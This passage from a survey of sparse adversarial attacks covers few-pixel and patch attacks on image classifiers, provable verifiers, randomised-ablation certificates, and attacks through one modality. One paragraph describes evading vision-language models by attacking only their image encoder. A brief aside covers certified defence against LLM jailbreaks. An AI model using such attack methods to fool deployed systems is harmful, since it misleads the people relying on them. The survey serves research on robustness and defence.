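With σ = 0.001, a coordinate that changes by 0.5 counts as 0.996 and one that changes by 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack can then follow gradients, alternating between seeking a misclassification and reducing the smoothed count. Each colour channel is a separate coordinate, so changing all three in one pixel adds up to three to the count.

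Sparse-PGD instead fixes the number of changed pixels, k, in advance. Zhong and Liu write the change to the image as colour changes multiplied by a mask, which is 1 at the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere. Gradient steps adjust the colours and a continuous score for every pixel, and the mask selects the k pixels with the highest scores. Small score changes usually leave the same pixels selected, so the search resets the scores to random values if the selection stays the same for three steps.

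One version of Sparse-PGD updates colours only at selected pixels, and another also updates colours at unselected pixels in case it selects those pixels later. Zhong and Liu combined both versions with a black-box random search in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, which counts an image as successfully attacked if any of the attacks succeeds.

Some attacks count groups of neighbouring pixels instead. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a smooth count in which a group adds about 1 as soon as anything in it changes. If each group is a pixel's three colours, changing all three adds about as much to the count as changing one. If the groups are overlapping windows, the count favours compact shapes. Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their attack has no fixed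 limit on the number of pixels it can change, so the rate alone is little evidence of sparsity.

Grouping pixels also reduces the attacker's choices. A 32 by 32 image has 900 possible 3 by 3 squares, compared with about 3 × 10²¹ ways to select any nine pixels. Patch attacks restrict the attacker further, to one contiguous region.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS), which starts with k random pixels and tries swapping some of them for others at each step. GRS uses the gradient to make promising pixels more likely to be added and weak ones more likely to be removed. The gradient's sign determines whether each new colour value is 0 or 1. GRS keeps a swap only if it reduces the correct label's lead, so it rejects swaps that the gradient wrongly predicted would help.

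### How many pixels current attacks need

The same paper compares GRS with the members of sparse-AutoAttack, giving each attack 10,000 steps. The table shows how many images the networks still classified correctly under every one of these attacks. It also counts images that a network got wrong before the attack as misclassified.

| Dataset and training | Networks | Pixels allowed | Still correct |
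|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | ResNet-18 | 5 | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | Five networks | 20 | 2.6–7.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Four networks | 20 | 3.9–11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse (sAT) | ResNet-18 | 20 | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse (sTRADES) | ResNet-18 | 20 | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | ResNet-50 | 20 / 50 / 100 | 15.0% / 2.0% / 0.3% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | Three convolutional networks | 20 / 50 / 100 | 9.5–16.9% / 3.2–6.1% / 0.4–2.9% |
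| ImageNet, L∞ | XCiT-S12 | 20 / 50 / 100 | 42.9% / 23.4% / 11.7% |

Changing ten pixels is enough to make the ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify practically every image. Changing fifty pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet photograph, makes the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify 98% of images. Both attacks work with colours inside the valid range, so few-pixel vulnerability extends well beyond the small networks of 2017.

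XCiT-S12, a vision transformer, resisted the attacks better than the convolutional networks. In the ImageNet tests of Shirian and colleagues, uncapped L1 attacks also succeeded less often against the transformer ViT-B/16 (64% to 76% of images) than against ResNet-50 (86% to 90%). The architecture may therefore matter, but the networks also differ in training, and no experiment here isolates the architecture's effect.

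### Robustness to one norm and attacks in another

Adversarial training within a small L∞ budget never includes images in which a pixel changes from black to white. Modas and colleagues used SparseFool to attack a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10. The attack had to change 2.44% of an image's pixels, or about 25, compared with 1.27%, or about 13, for an ordinary network. They call this only a slight improvement, since the attack still succeeded by changing very few pixels.

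The newer results also show real but limited protection. On CIFAR-10, networks with L∞ training still classified 3% to 7% of images correctly when the attacker could change 20 pixels, while the ordinary network classified almost none correctly when the attacker could change ten. On ImageNet at 20 pixels, only one of the three L∞-trained convolutional networks did better than the ordinary one, and only slightly (16.9% against 15.0%). Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from 92.7% to 82.2% in the experiment by Modas and colleagues, so the table somewhat understates the protection for images that a network classified correctly before the attack.

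L2 training isn't clearly better than L∞ training as preparation for sparse attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares two pairs of networks. The networks in each pair share a design and a research team but differ in the training norm. Under a 20-pixel attack, the L∞-trained network in one pair still classified 4.2% of images correctly, and the L2-trained network 3.9%. In the other pair, the figures were 2.6% after L∞ training and 6.2% after L2 training.

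Training on sparse changes makes a much larger difference. Zhong and Liu used Sparse-PGD to generate training examples, which is practical because the attack finds strong changes in few steps. Two networks from this line of work, sAT and sTRADES, were trained against changes to 120 pixels. sTRADES uses TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. Under attacks on 20 pixels, sAT classified 32% of images correctly and sTRADES 56%, compared with at most 11% for the other CIFAR-10 networks.

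Some of the apparent robustness of sAT and sTRADES came from weaknesses in the attack used to train them. The two versions of Sparse-PGD left 75% of images correctly classified on sAT and 81% to 84% on sTRADES. Random search, which ignores gradients, reduced these figures to 35% and 61%, and all the attacks together reduced them to 32% and 56%. Training had partly made the networks' gradients misleading. The gradient's ranking of candidate pixels had become negatively correlated with their real effects, so attacks that relied on it often chose pixels poorly.

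The gap between 56% and 11% is still too large to dismiss, because every network faced the same combination of attacks. It is also relevant to the conjecture by Shamir and colleagues that adversarial training can't remove sparse adversarial examples. Twenty pixels is more than the K + 1 = 11 coordinates they estimated would be enough, but their construction allowed unlimited pixel values, and the images that survived the attacks haven't been proven robust. The results suggest that training can at least make few-pixel adversarial examples with valid pixel values much rarer or harder to find.

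### Fewer pixels without a change in the boundary

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the number of pixels needed to change a label. A better search can lower that bound without any change to the network or its decision boundary.

On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network with five pixels allowed, the proportion of images still classified correctly ranged from 6.0% to 61.1%, depending on the attack. Changing a single rule in GRS, so that it accepted every proposed swap instead of only those that reduced the correct label's lead, raised the proportion from 6.0% to 17.5%. On one L∞-trained network, the same change raised it from 4.6% to 26.1%.

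*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a worked example to show why the rule matters. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attacker who may change 20 pixels needs ten helpful ones among them. An attacker who tries sets of pixels blindly succeeds at most about once in 70 million attempts. Against the same boundary, an attacker who swaps pixels at random but keeps every swap that increases the number of helpful pixels needs about 300 attempts on average.

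Which search method needs fewer pixels can also depend on the dataset. Modas and colleagues ran the differential-evolution attack with a growing number of pixels on 100 images and compared it with SparseFool on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, the differential-evolution attack typically needed about two pixels and SparseFool needed 11 to 13. On MNIST, the differential-evolution attack needed about 74 and SparseFool needed 13. Either method alone would have greatly overstated the number of pixels needed on one of the datasets. The datasets would also have seemed far apart if measured only with differential evolution, and almost the same if measured only with SparseFool.

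Comparing networks under a single attack can mislead in the same way. Under projected Sparse-PGD, the L∞-trained XCiT still classified 9.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, within the 8.7% to 10.0% range of the four L∞-trained convolutional networks. Under random search, XCiT classified 16.3% correctly, while the others classified at most 9.2%. A difference between boundaries is more credible when several different kinds of search find it, so the sparse-trained networks provide better evidence than the lowest accuracy reached by any single attack.

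Even the strongest searches miss some vulnerable images. In five-pixel attacks on the ordinary network, GRS alone left 6.0% of images correctly classified and sparse-AutoAttack alone left 5.7%, but using both left 5.0%. For one pixel, an exhaustive search can determine whether any change would cause a misclassification.

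## Exhaustive search and proofs that no few-pixel attack exists

When a few-pixel attack on an image fails, a better search might still succeed, but a proof can rule out every such attack on that image. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the images that a k-pixel attacker can reach as a union of flat slices of the input space, one for each choice of k pixels. A proof of robustness shows that the decision boundary does not cross any of these slices.

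There are far too many permitted images to try one by one. A single pixel in a 32 by 32 colour photograph can be in any of 1,024 positions and take any of 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. Testing them all would take nearly five hours at a million classifications a second. Changing one pixel of a greyscale MNIST digit allows only about 200,000 possibilities, but changing two allows 20 billion. In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) point out that there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from 784. Each choice allows about a trillion combinations of brightness.

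Trying every image could also miss a small part of the boundary that passes between two adjacent brightness steps. Provers check whole ranges of values instead.

### Attackable pixels and pairs on ten digits

In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to ReLU networks with a tool called DeepCheck. It records which units are on for a given image. As long as that set doesn't change, every score is a linear function of the pixels. To test a pixel, DeepCheck uses a constraint solver to look for a permitted value that changes the label without changing which units are on.

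One test used ten MNIST training images, one of each digit, and a network with 92% accuracy and only ten units per layer. Every image had at least one pixel that could change the label on its own. The 2, 3 and 6 had exactly one such pixel each, while the 0 had 25, the 5 had 36 and the 7 had 47.

How far a pixel's value could change mattered as well as its slope. When Gopinath and colleagues tested pixels in order of the size of their slopes, they had to try as many as 254 to find one that worked, but at most 21 when they first multiplied each slope by the pixel's value.

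For two-pixel attacks, they took the 39 pixels that ranked highest on this product, which form 741 pairs. On the 3, 93 pairs worked. Of these, 38 were all the pairs containing the pixel that worked alone, since the attacker can leave the other pixel unchanged. In the other 55, neither pixel worked alone. Every image had such pairs, from 10 on the 2 to 186 on the 6.

In the two-dimensional slice for such a pair, the permitted values form a rectangle, and the boundary cuts off one corner. Changing one pixel moves the image along a horizontal or vertical line that doesn't reach the boundary within the rectangle. A flat boundary can produce this pattern. If the correct label leads by 1 and each pixel can reduce the lead by up to 0.6, changing either pixel alone leaves the label the same, but changing both can reduce the lead by 1.2 and change the label. The pairs are therefore not evidence that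 the boundary bends. DeepCheck could not have found such evidence, because it searches within one linear region, where the boundary between two classes is always flat. But the pairs do show that proving no one-pixel attack exists does not rule out two-pixel attacks.

The counts are also lower bounds, because the search covered only one linear region. A pixel that can't change the label within that region may change it after switching a unit on or off, so a few of the 55 pairs may contain a pixel that works alone. With ten training images and one tiny network, the study is too small to show how common attackable pixels are.

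### Proving many pixel sets safe at once

To rule out an attack, a verifier has to account for units that switch on or off. The usual method, linear bound propagation, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. For example, if a unit's input z must lie between −1 and 3, its output is at least 0 and at most 0.75(z + 1). Combining these lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the correct label's lead over a rival. If the smallest value of this function over the permitted images is positive for every rival, the label cannot change. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the lines may be too loose.

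Nobody can repeat this for 2.4 trillion sets of pixels. Calzone, a verifier that Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented at the SPLASH 2023 conference, proves larger sets safe instead. If no change to a block of 50 pixels alters the label, then no change to any five of them does either, so one proof covers all 2.1 million five-pixel sets in the block.

Every set of k pixels must lie within at least one block. Such a collection of blocks is called a covering design. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, and the seven three-pixel blocks 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356 contain all of them. Covering every five-pixel set in an MNIST image takes at least 1.15 million blocks of 50 pixels, or at least 32,000 blocks of 100. Larger blocks are harder to prove safe, so the best block size is a compromise between the number of blocks and the difficulty of each proof.

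Calzone works as follows, as Deng and colleagues describe it:

1. Sample blocks of various sizes, record how often the bounds prove them safe and how long this takes, and plan the sizes that should minimise the total time.
2. Cover the whole image with blocks of the first planned size and try to prove each one safe.
3. Replace any block that fails with a covering of it by smaller blocks, and try again.
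4. If a block of exactly k pixels fails, pass it to an exact solver, which either proves it safe or returns an adversarial example.

Given enough time, this procedure determines for every image whether a few-pixel attack exists, which is why its designers call it complete. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced a successor, CoVerD, which mixes blocks of different sizes and chooses among coverings by predicting how much computation each would need.

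Both verifiers let every pixel in a block change at once, although the attacker can change only k. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tightened the bounds by enforcing this limit. They minimise a linear function by applying only the k pixel changes that lower it most, much like the sorting rule for attacking a linear score. In their worked example, a unit in a small network starts at 3.95, and three pixels can lower it by 11.55, 3 and 1.4. The unit can fall to −12 if all three may change, but only to −10.6 if two may change. Tighter limits like this on the inner units raise the lower bound on the network's output from −1 to 0.05, which is enough for a proof.

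They also found that the smallest convex set containing every k-pixel change is the part of a stretched L1 ball that lies within the valid pixel range. The whole ball is a poor substitute, even though it has almost the same volume in high dimensions, because its corners extend far beyond the valid range. The minimum over the ball uses k times the single largest contribution, whereas the exact bound adds up the k largest. In their tests with more than four pixels, bounds from the ball were worse than bounds that let the entire block change.

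Even the exact bound often fails when applied to a whole image at once. With one pixel allowed to change, it proved 94 of the 97 safe images safe on a fully connected MNIST network, but only 36 of 95 on a convolutional one and none of 61 on a CIFAR-10 network. The totals come from Calzone, which determines exactly whether a one-pixel attack exists. The CIFAR-10 network, which was small and adversarially trained, classified 70 of 100 photographs correctly. No one-pixel change alters the label for 61 of those, but some change does for the other nine (13%). That rate is lower than the 23% to 35% that Su and colleagues reached with their search, but they attacked larger networks without adversarial training.

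The new bound is more useful inside CoVerD, which applies it to blocks of up to 200 pixels. It made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, in tests on eight GPUs with a limit of five hours per image.

### How far the proofs reach

FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, can also divide the problem by fixing some of the changed pixels and leaving the others free. If an attacker who can change five pixels must change pixel 300, for example, only four changes are left for the pixels that lower the bound most. If the bound stays positive, one proof covers all 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that contain pixel 300. If not, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel and tries again. It samples cases beforehand and picks the starting point with the lowest predicted running time. On one network with five pixels allowed, it proved 61 of 70 images safe, compared with 56 using only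 covering designs and 49 using only fixed pixels.

They tested 13 networks. Eleven, with 384 to 4,504 neurons each, classify MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table adds up the results for these eleven, which correctly classified 1,058 of 1,100 images (100 per network). The attacks came from σ-zero, the gradient-based sparse attack described earlier.

| Pixels allowed | Proved safe | Attack known beforehand | Neither |
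|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 118 | 0 |
| 4 | 839 | 209 | 10 |
| 5 | 641 | 318 | 99 |
| 6 | 367 | 412 | 279 |

With three pixels, every case is resolved, and 89% of the correctly classified images have no adversarial example while 11% have one. σ-zero therefore found an attack on every image that had one, which the attack alone could not have shown. With six pixels, about a quarter of the cases remain unresolved.

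Deng and colleagues report success rates only for images without a known attack. FocusBranch proved that no five-pixel attack exists for 641 of these 740 images, or 87%. Those 641 are 61% of all correctly classified images. With the same half-hour limit per image, the older verifiers proved this for 375 images (CoVerD with the tighter bound) and 100 images (the original CoVerD). FocusBranch's successful five-pixel proofs took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, on a server with four GPUs. Some of its advantage comes from processing many subproblems in parallel, which CoVerD with the tighter bound can't do.

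Training can increase the number of images proved safe without moving the decision boundary much farther from them. Deng and colleagues trained a version of one MNIST network specifically to be provable against sparse changes. At five pixels, the number of images proved safe rose from 47 to 61, while the number without a known attack rose only from 68 to 70. Most of the gain in proofs seems to come from the network's tighter bounds.

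Scale is the main limit. On the largest network, with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine MNIST images safe against three-pixel attacks, in an average of 13 minutes. The CIFAR-10 test used ten photographs and one network with 4,852 neurons. Five of the photographs had no known three-pixel attack, and FocusBranch proved four of those safe. The ResNet-18 that researchers commonly attack on CIFAR-10 has more than 500,000 ReLU outputs, far more than these verifiers have handled.

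A proof that no few-pixel attack exists also guarantees little about dense changes. Suppose a classifier uses a linear score in which all 784 pixels have equal weight and can move through their full range. An image can then pass a five-pixel proof and still be mislabelled when every pixel changes by less than two brightness steps out of 255.

### Randomised ablation

An alternative is to build a new classifier that is easier to reason about. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) classify many copies of an image, each with all but a small random selection of pixels blanked out, and return the most common label. An attacker who changes k pixels can affect only the copies that keep at least one of them.

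Let the image have N pixels and each copy keep u. The probability that a copy keeps none of the changed pixels is

C(N − k, u) / C(N, u),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Call one minus this probability Δ. In the worst case, the attacker turns a share Δ of the votes from the winning label to its closest rival. The lead then shrinks by 2Δ, so the label is safe if the lead is larger than that.

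An image of ten pixels has 45 possible copies that keep two pixels. If the attacker changes one pixel, 36 of those copies don't contain it. Δ is then 9/45, or 20%, and the winner needs a lead of more than 40 percentage points, so a vote of 75% to 25% is safe. If the attacker changes two pixels, only 28 copies are unaffected, Δ rises to 38%, and the same vote is no longer enough.

This argument covers every choice of k pixels at once, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of possible sets. Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of eight pixels on MNIST, where there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose the eight, and 16 pixels on ImageNet. An earlier method based on random noise had reached medians of four on MNIST and one on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) defines this median as the largest number of pixels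 at which at least half the test images still have a certified correct label. It also notes that Jia and colleagues later derived a tighter certificate from the same votes.

The classifier has to work from very little of the image, which lowers its accuracy. For an eight-pixel certificate on MNIST, a copy can keep at most 64 of the 784 pixels, even if the vote is unanimous. Levine and Feizi report that accuracy on MNIST fell by about 2.3% in the setting where attacks needed a median of 31 pixels.

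Certificates that cover more pixels are much harder to obtain. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applied randomised ablation while allowing up to 25 pixels to change anywhere in the image.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified against 25 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| MNIST | 10 | 75.0% | 5.4% |
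| MNIST | 20 | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| MNIST | 25 | 93.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.3% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74.7% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the formula. When copies of an MNIST image keep 20 pixels, Δ is 48%, so only a nearly unanimous vote is enough. At 25 pixels, Δ is 56%, and no vote is enough, however robust the classifier really is.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies the same formula to the tokens of a text prompt. It shows that the formula gives no certificate when the model receives every token, and takes this to confirm that ordinary language models have "zero certified robustness against token substitution". That conclusion holds only for this certification method. The counting argument also certifies nothing for an ordinary image classifier, yet FocusBranch proves hundreds of images safe on such networks.

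### Proofs about the network and proofs about the vote

Calzone, CoVerD and FocusBranch prove facts about the decision boundary of the network they are given. An ablation certificate describes the boundary of the voting classifier, which can be very different. Suppose a network labels every sparse copy correctly, but its label for a complete image depends only on one corner pixel. The certificates remain valid because the vote uses only sparse copies, but an attacker can fool the network itself by changing that pixel.

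The guarantees also differ in strength. There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the voting shares are estimated from a random sample, and each certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, 95% in the table above. The protection also requires running the whole vote for every image. A complete verifier leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged, but it must be run again for each image.

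On MNIST, the two approaches can now certify images against changes to similar numbers of pixels. In the 2026 tests, one convolutional network with 3,604 neurons classified 94 of 100 digits correctly, and FocusBranch proved 55 of those 94 safe against six-pixel attacks. By the definition above, the network's median certificate on the 94 images is at least six, compared with eight for ablation. On ImageNet, only ablation has produced certificates of any size, because the networks are too large for the complete verifiers.

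Another advantage of ablation is that its counting argument doesn't depend on limits on pixel values. A copy that leaves out a changed pixel is unaffected, however large the change. The MNIST images certified against 25 pixels are therefore safe against changes of any size to any 25 pixels, which is more than the K + 1 = 11 that Shamir, Safran and colleagues estimated would be enough for an attack. This doesn't refute their conjecture, which concerns piecewise linear networks and exempts defences that add random noise. Their construction requires the attacker to steer the output along a continuous path, which is impossible here because the share of votes jumps when a copy's label changes.

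## Attacks on one part of an input: patches, objects, sensors and text

An attacker outside the laboratory can rarely change scattered pixels. A sticker on a road sign covers one contiguous region of a photograph, and someone who tampers with one sensor usually leaves the others alone. Godfrey and colleagues cite such limits as one reason for studying subspaces, and give the example of an attacker who can change only 50 of a system's 500 input values.

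### A patch as a low-dimensional attack

A patch is a contiguous region of an image whose content the attacker controls. A 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 photograph covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attacker controls m = 3,072 of the d = 150,528 input values.

Under the linear law for L∞ budgets, changing m of the d coordinates by ε has the same effect as changing all of them by ε·m/d. If every value in the patch changes by its full range, ε is 1 and the equivalent change is 0.0204, or roughly 5/255 on every pixel. That would be a strong attack, since the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the predicted labels of most ImageNet images with a limit of 10/255, and a perturbation tailored to one image can be smaller.

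The figure of 5/255 is only a rough guide because the law assumes that the coordinates are a random sample of the whole image, while a patch covers a single region. Suppose a quarter of the image contains three-quarters of a linear score's total absolute weight, spread evenly within it. A patch inside that quarter is then worth about 16/255, and a patch outside it less than 2/255. The larger figure is the relevant one because the attacker can choose among 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions.

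Other assumptions make the estimate too generous. A pixel value can move through its full range only if it starts at one end and the helpful direction leads to the other. If both directions are equally likely to help, the average possible change is half the range, which reduces 5/255 to 2.6/255. The linear approximation is also less reliable for such large changes. In the few-pixel experiments on ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted almost nothing about the effect of changing a single pixel by a large amount. A patch makes about a thousand such changes side by side, and the same network units combine them.

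### Noise fitted to one photograph

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, tested patches on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Each patch replaced a 42 by 42 square of a 299 by 299 photograph, again about 2% of the pixels, and they placed it near a corner to avoid covering the main object. They optimized the patch with gradient steps that raised the score of a chosen wrong class and lowered the score of whichever class scored highest at the time.

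In their first experiment, each square was fitted to one photograph and one position, and its values could go beyond the range of a real image. The network gave the chosen label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of attempts, and some wrong label in 98%. (The paper gives the number of attempts as 100 in one place and 110 in another.) But shifting the square by one pixel restored the original label with high confidence. The attack also failed when the square was moved to another photograph, unless a border of the original photograph moved with it.

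Karmon and colleagues then fitted each square to 100 photographs at once, with a new random position at every step. They made 14 of these, one per target class, and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs:

| Values allowed in the square | Any wrong label | Chosen label | Chosen label with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 89% | 43% |
| Valid image range | 78.9% | 74.1% | 28.3% |

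The second row is the relevant one for real images. Limiting pixel values lowers the success rate, but much less than it did for the scattered-pixel version of DeepFool, probably because the attacker here can adjust over 5,000 values.

### Patches for any background

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had already trained patches over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, with printing in mind. They optimised one patch against five ImageNet networks together to make any scene look like a toaster. To imitate an attacker without access to the target network, they also trained a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 test photographs. As a control, they pasted a photograph of a real toaster in the same way, and it did much worse than the patches.

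These patches had to be larger than those in the later study. Karmon and colleagues report that a patch built with access to the network had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, and a disguised patch had to cover about 35%. The comparison is inexact because Brown and colleagues also varied the patch's size and rotation.

In the physical demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it classified the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence. The patch also had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The demonstration shows that a patch can still work after being printed and photographed, although a test on one tabletop can't establish how often it does.

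Brown and colleagues describe two other physical attacks from the same period. Printed eyeglass frames made face recognition software identify the wearer as another chosen person, but each pair was designed for one attacker's face and a fixed orientation. Stop signs altered with either a poster over the whole sign or several stickers fooled road-sign classifiers. Only the sticker attack is limited to small parts of the sign. Position matters for physical patches too. *PS-GAN*, reviewed in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), uses a visual attention map to decide where to put a patch.

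### A nearby boundary or strong evidence?

A patch might succeed because the decision boundary is already close to the image in some direction that the patch allows. Alternatively, it might contain patterns that the network treats as strong enough evidence for another class to outweigh the rest of the image. The second kind of patch should keep working when it moves to a new position or background, but there is no reason to expect this of a change tuned to one image's gradient.

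Noise fitted to one photograph seems finely tuned, since shifting it by one pixel makes it fail, but its success doesn't show that the decision boundary is near. Changing each of the 5,292 values in a 42 by 42 square by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 22. That is a very loose upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and dense attacks had already given much tighter ones.

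Universal patches, which work on any background, fit the second explanation better. In the 32 by 32 example, a patch fitted to one photograph is a single point in a 3,072-dimensional slice through that photograph. A universal patch fixes those 3,072 coordinates while the other 147,456 vary between photographs, and the label mostly stays the same. Local slopes around one image can't explain why so many backgrounds give the same result.

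The appearance of the patches also suggests that they supply evidence for the target class. Karmon and colleagues found that many of them, especially those limited to valid colours, contained fur, eyes or a rough miniature of the target class. Baseball patches succeeded 98% of the time on bananas, compared with 6% for volcano patches. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small square can hold the local texture of a baseball more easily than the overall shape of a volcano, but this is only a reasonable guess because they used just 14 target classes. Heshmati and colleagues similarly report that, when the network is adversarially trained, their group-sparse attack replaces key regions of an image with features of the target class.

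Brown and colleagues argue that their patches work by standing out more than any real object in the image. An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn which object stands out most. They predict that a system that labels each object separately would label the patch a toaster and leave its other labels unchanged.

Karmon and colleagues dispute this. They used gradient steps over the whole of each patched image to restore its original label, and recorded which pixels had to change. Much of the change fell outside the patch, and in some cases almost all of it did. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) concludes that this result invalidated the salience claim.

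That conclusion goes too far, because the gradient identifies the pixels where a small change would do the most to restore the label, and these need not be the pixels that caused the error. Suppose the patch contributes tanh(z) to the wrong class's score, a function that levels off near 1. At z = 5 the contribution is almost 1, but the slope is only about 0.0002, so gradient steps would barely change the patch, even though putting back the original pixels would certainly restore the label. The experiment does show that gradient maps are an unreliable way to find a patch.

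### How a small region can outweigh the rest

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which helps explain why a patch can work anywhere in the image. How far the patch's influence spreads depends on the size of the network's receptive fields.

A network could score square windows 17 pixels wide, placed every 8 pixels, and average the scores. A 224 by 224 image has 26 × 26 = 676 windows, and a 32 by 32 patch overlaps at most 36 of them. If the other 640 windows favour the correct class by an average of 1 point, the 36 must favour the wrong class by an average of about 18 points to change the prediction. Nothing in an ordinary network prevents such extreme scores. If each window casts one vote instead, the patch controls at most 5.3% of the votes and cannot overturn a lead of more than 10.7 percentage points.

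Several certified defences use small receptive fields in roughly this way. The drawback is that no window contains much of the object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the best of these defences reaches about 55% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 80% to 90% for leading undefended networks.

Vision transformers have no such restriction on receptive fields. A common design cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and every square can influence every other from the first layer. This influence depends on attention weights, which are proportional to the exponential of a matching score. If 195 squares have equal scores and the remaining one scores 8 points higher, it receives 94% of the weight, so one altered square can in principle dominate the calculation.

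Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested patches on four transformers that they had retrained to tell pictures of people from pictures without people. Simulated creases imitated the folds in clothing. The share of pictures of people that each model then missed was:

- 40.0% for a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.
- 66.4% for the same design pretrained on ordinary ImageNet.
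- 65.2% for DINOv3 and 99.97% for the older DINO, both trained without human labels.

These rates are weak evidence about small regions, because the patches were resized to 30–60% of the image. A patch that large can hide most of a person, so a test with a plain square of the same size would be needed to separate the effect of hiding from the effect of the pattern. Cools and colleagues think more pretraining data made the first model more resistant. That is plausible, but they compared only one model of each kind, and the patches were optimised for different numbers of steps.

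### Control of one sensor or modality

A system may combine a camera with other sensors, or an image with text. Each kind of input is called a modality, and an attacker may control only one of them. In the example where the attacker controls 50 of 500 inputs, the linear law predicts that the attacker needs about 3.2 times the usual budget in L2, or ten times in L∞.

But the inputs from one sensor are not a random sample. If the 50 values from that sensor account for half of the squared length of a linear score's weights, the attacker needs only √2 ≈ 1.4 times the full-space L2 distance. If the classifier ignores that sensor, no change to its values can alter the classification. The calculation also depends on units, since a distance in metres and a brightness between 0 and 1 must be scaled before a single L2 limit can apply to both. Godfrey and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so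 their experiments support the law for random pixels but do not test it for whole sensors.

The way a system combines its sensors can limit the damage from an attack on one of them. Suppose the system averages the class probabilities from three separate classifiers, one per sensor. At worst, the attacker can make one classifier assign probability 1 to a wrong class, which gives that class a lead of 1 over the correct class. The system still predicts the correct class if that class's leads over the wrong one in the other two classifiers add up to more than 1. A network that mixes the sensors in its early layers has no such guarantee, because one sensor's input can change how the network processes the others.

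Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, give the clearest current example of an attack through one modality. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model then combines with the text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks only the encoder. Computing gradients without the language model saves memory and time, and the paper reports that the attack remains effective on several models. This makes geometric sense because if a change moves the encoder's output close to its output for a different picture, the language model receives nearly the same numbers as it would for that picture.

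A shared encoder also passes its weaknesses and improvements on to the models that use it. *InfraPatch* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial training of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, improved the robustness of larger models that reuse it. The paper studies greyscale patches on models adapted to infrared images, and notes that earlier evaluations mostly allowed small changes to the whole image or covered a single task. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) studies patches made by an attacker who sees only the model's answers.

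Decision boundaries are also less precisely defined for vision-language models, which can produce any number of sentences, than for classifiers with K labels. Researchers have to decide which answers count as the same before they can say that a change to the input has crossed a boundary.

### Changing a few words

In text classification, the natural counterpart of a few-pixel attack is replacing a few words. The number of replaced words is an L0 distance that counts words instead of coordinates. L2 distance is harder to apply because no sentence lies halfway between one containing "superb" and one containing "good".

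A neural text classifier converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and has an ordinary decision boundary in the embedding space. But only scattered points in that space correspond to real words. A sentence can therefore lie very close to the boundary even though no permitted word replacement crosses it. A single replacement can also move the sentence far enough to cross a distant boundary.

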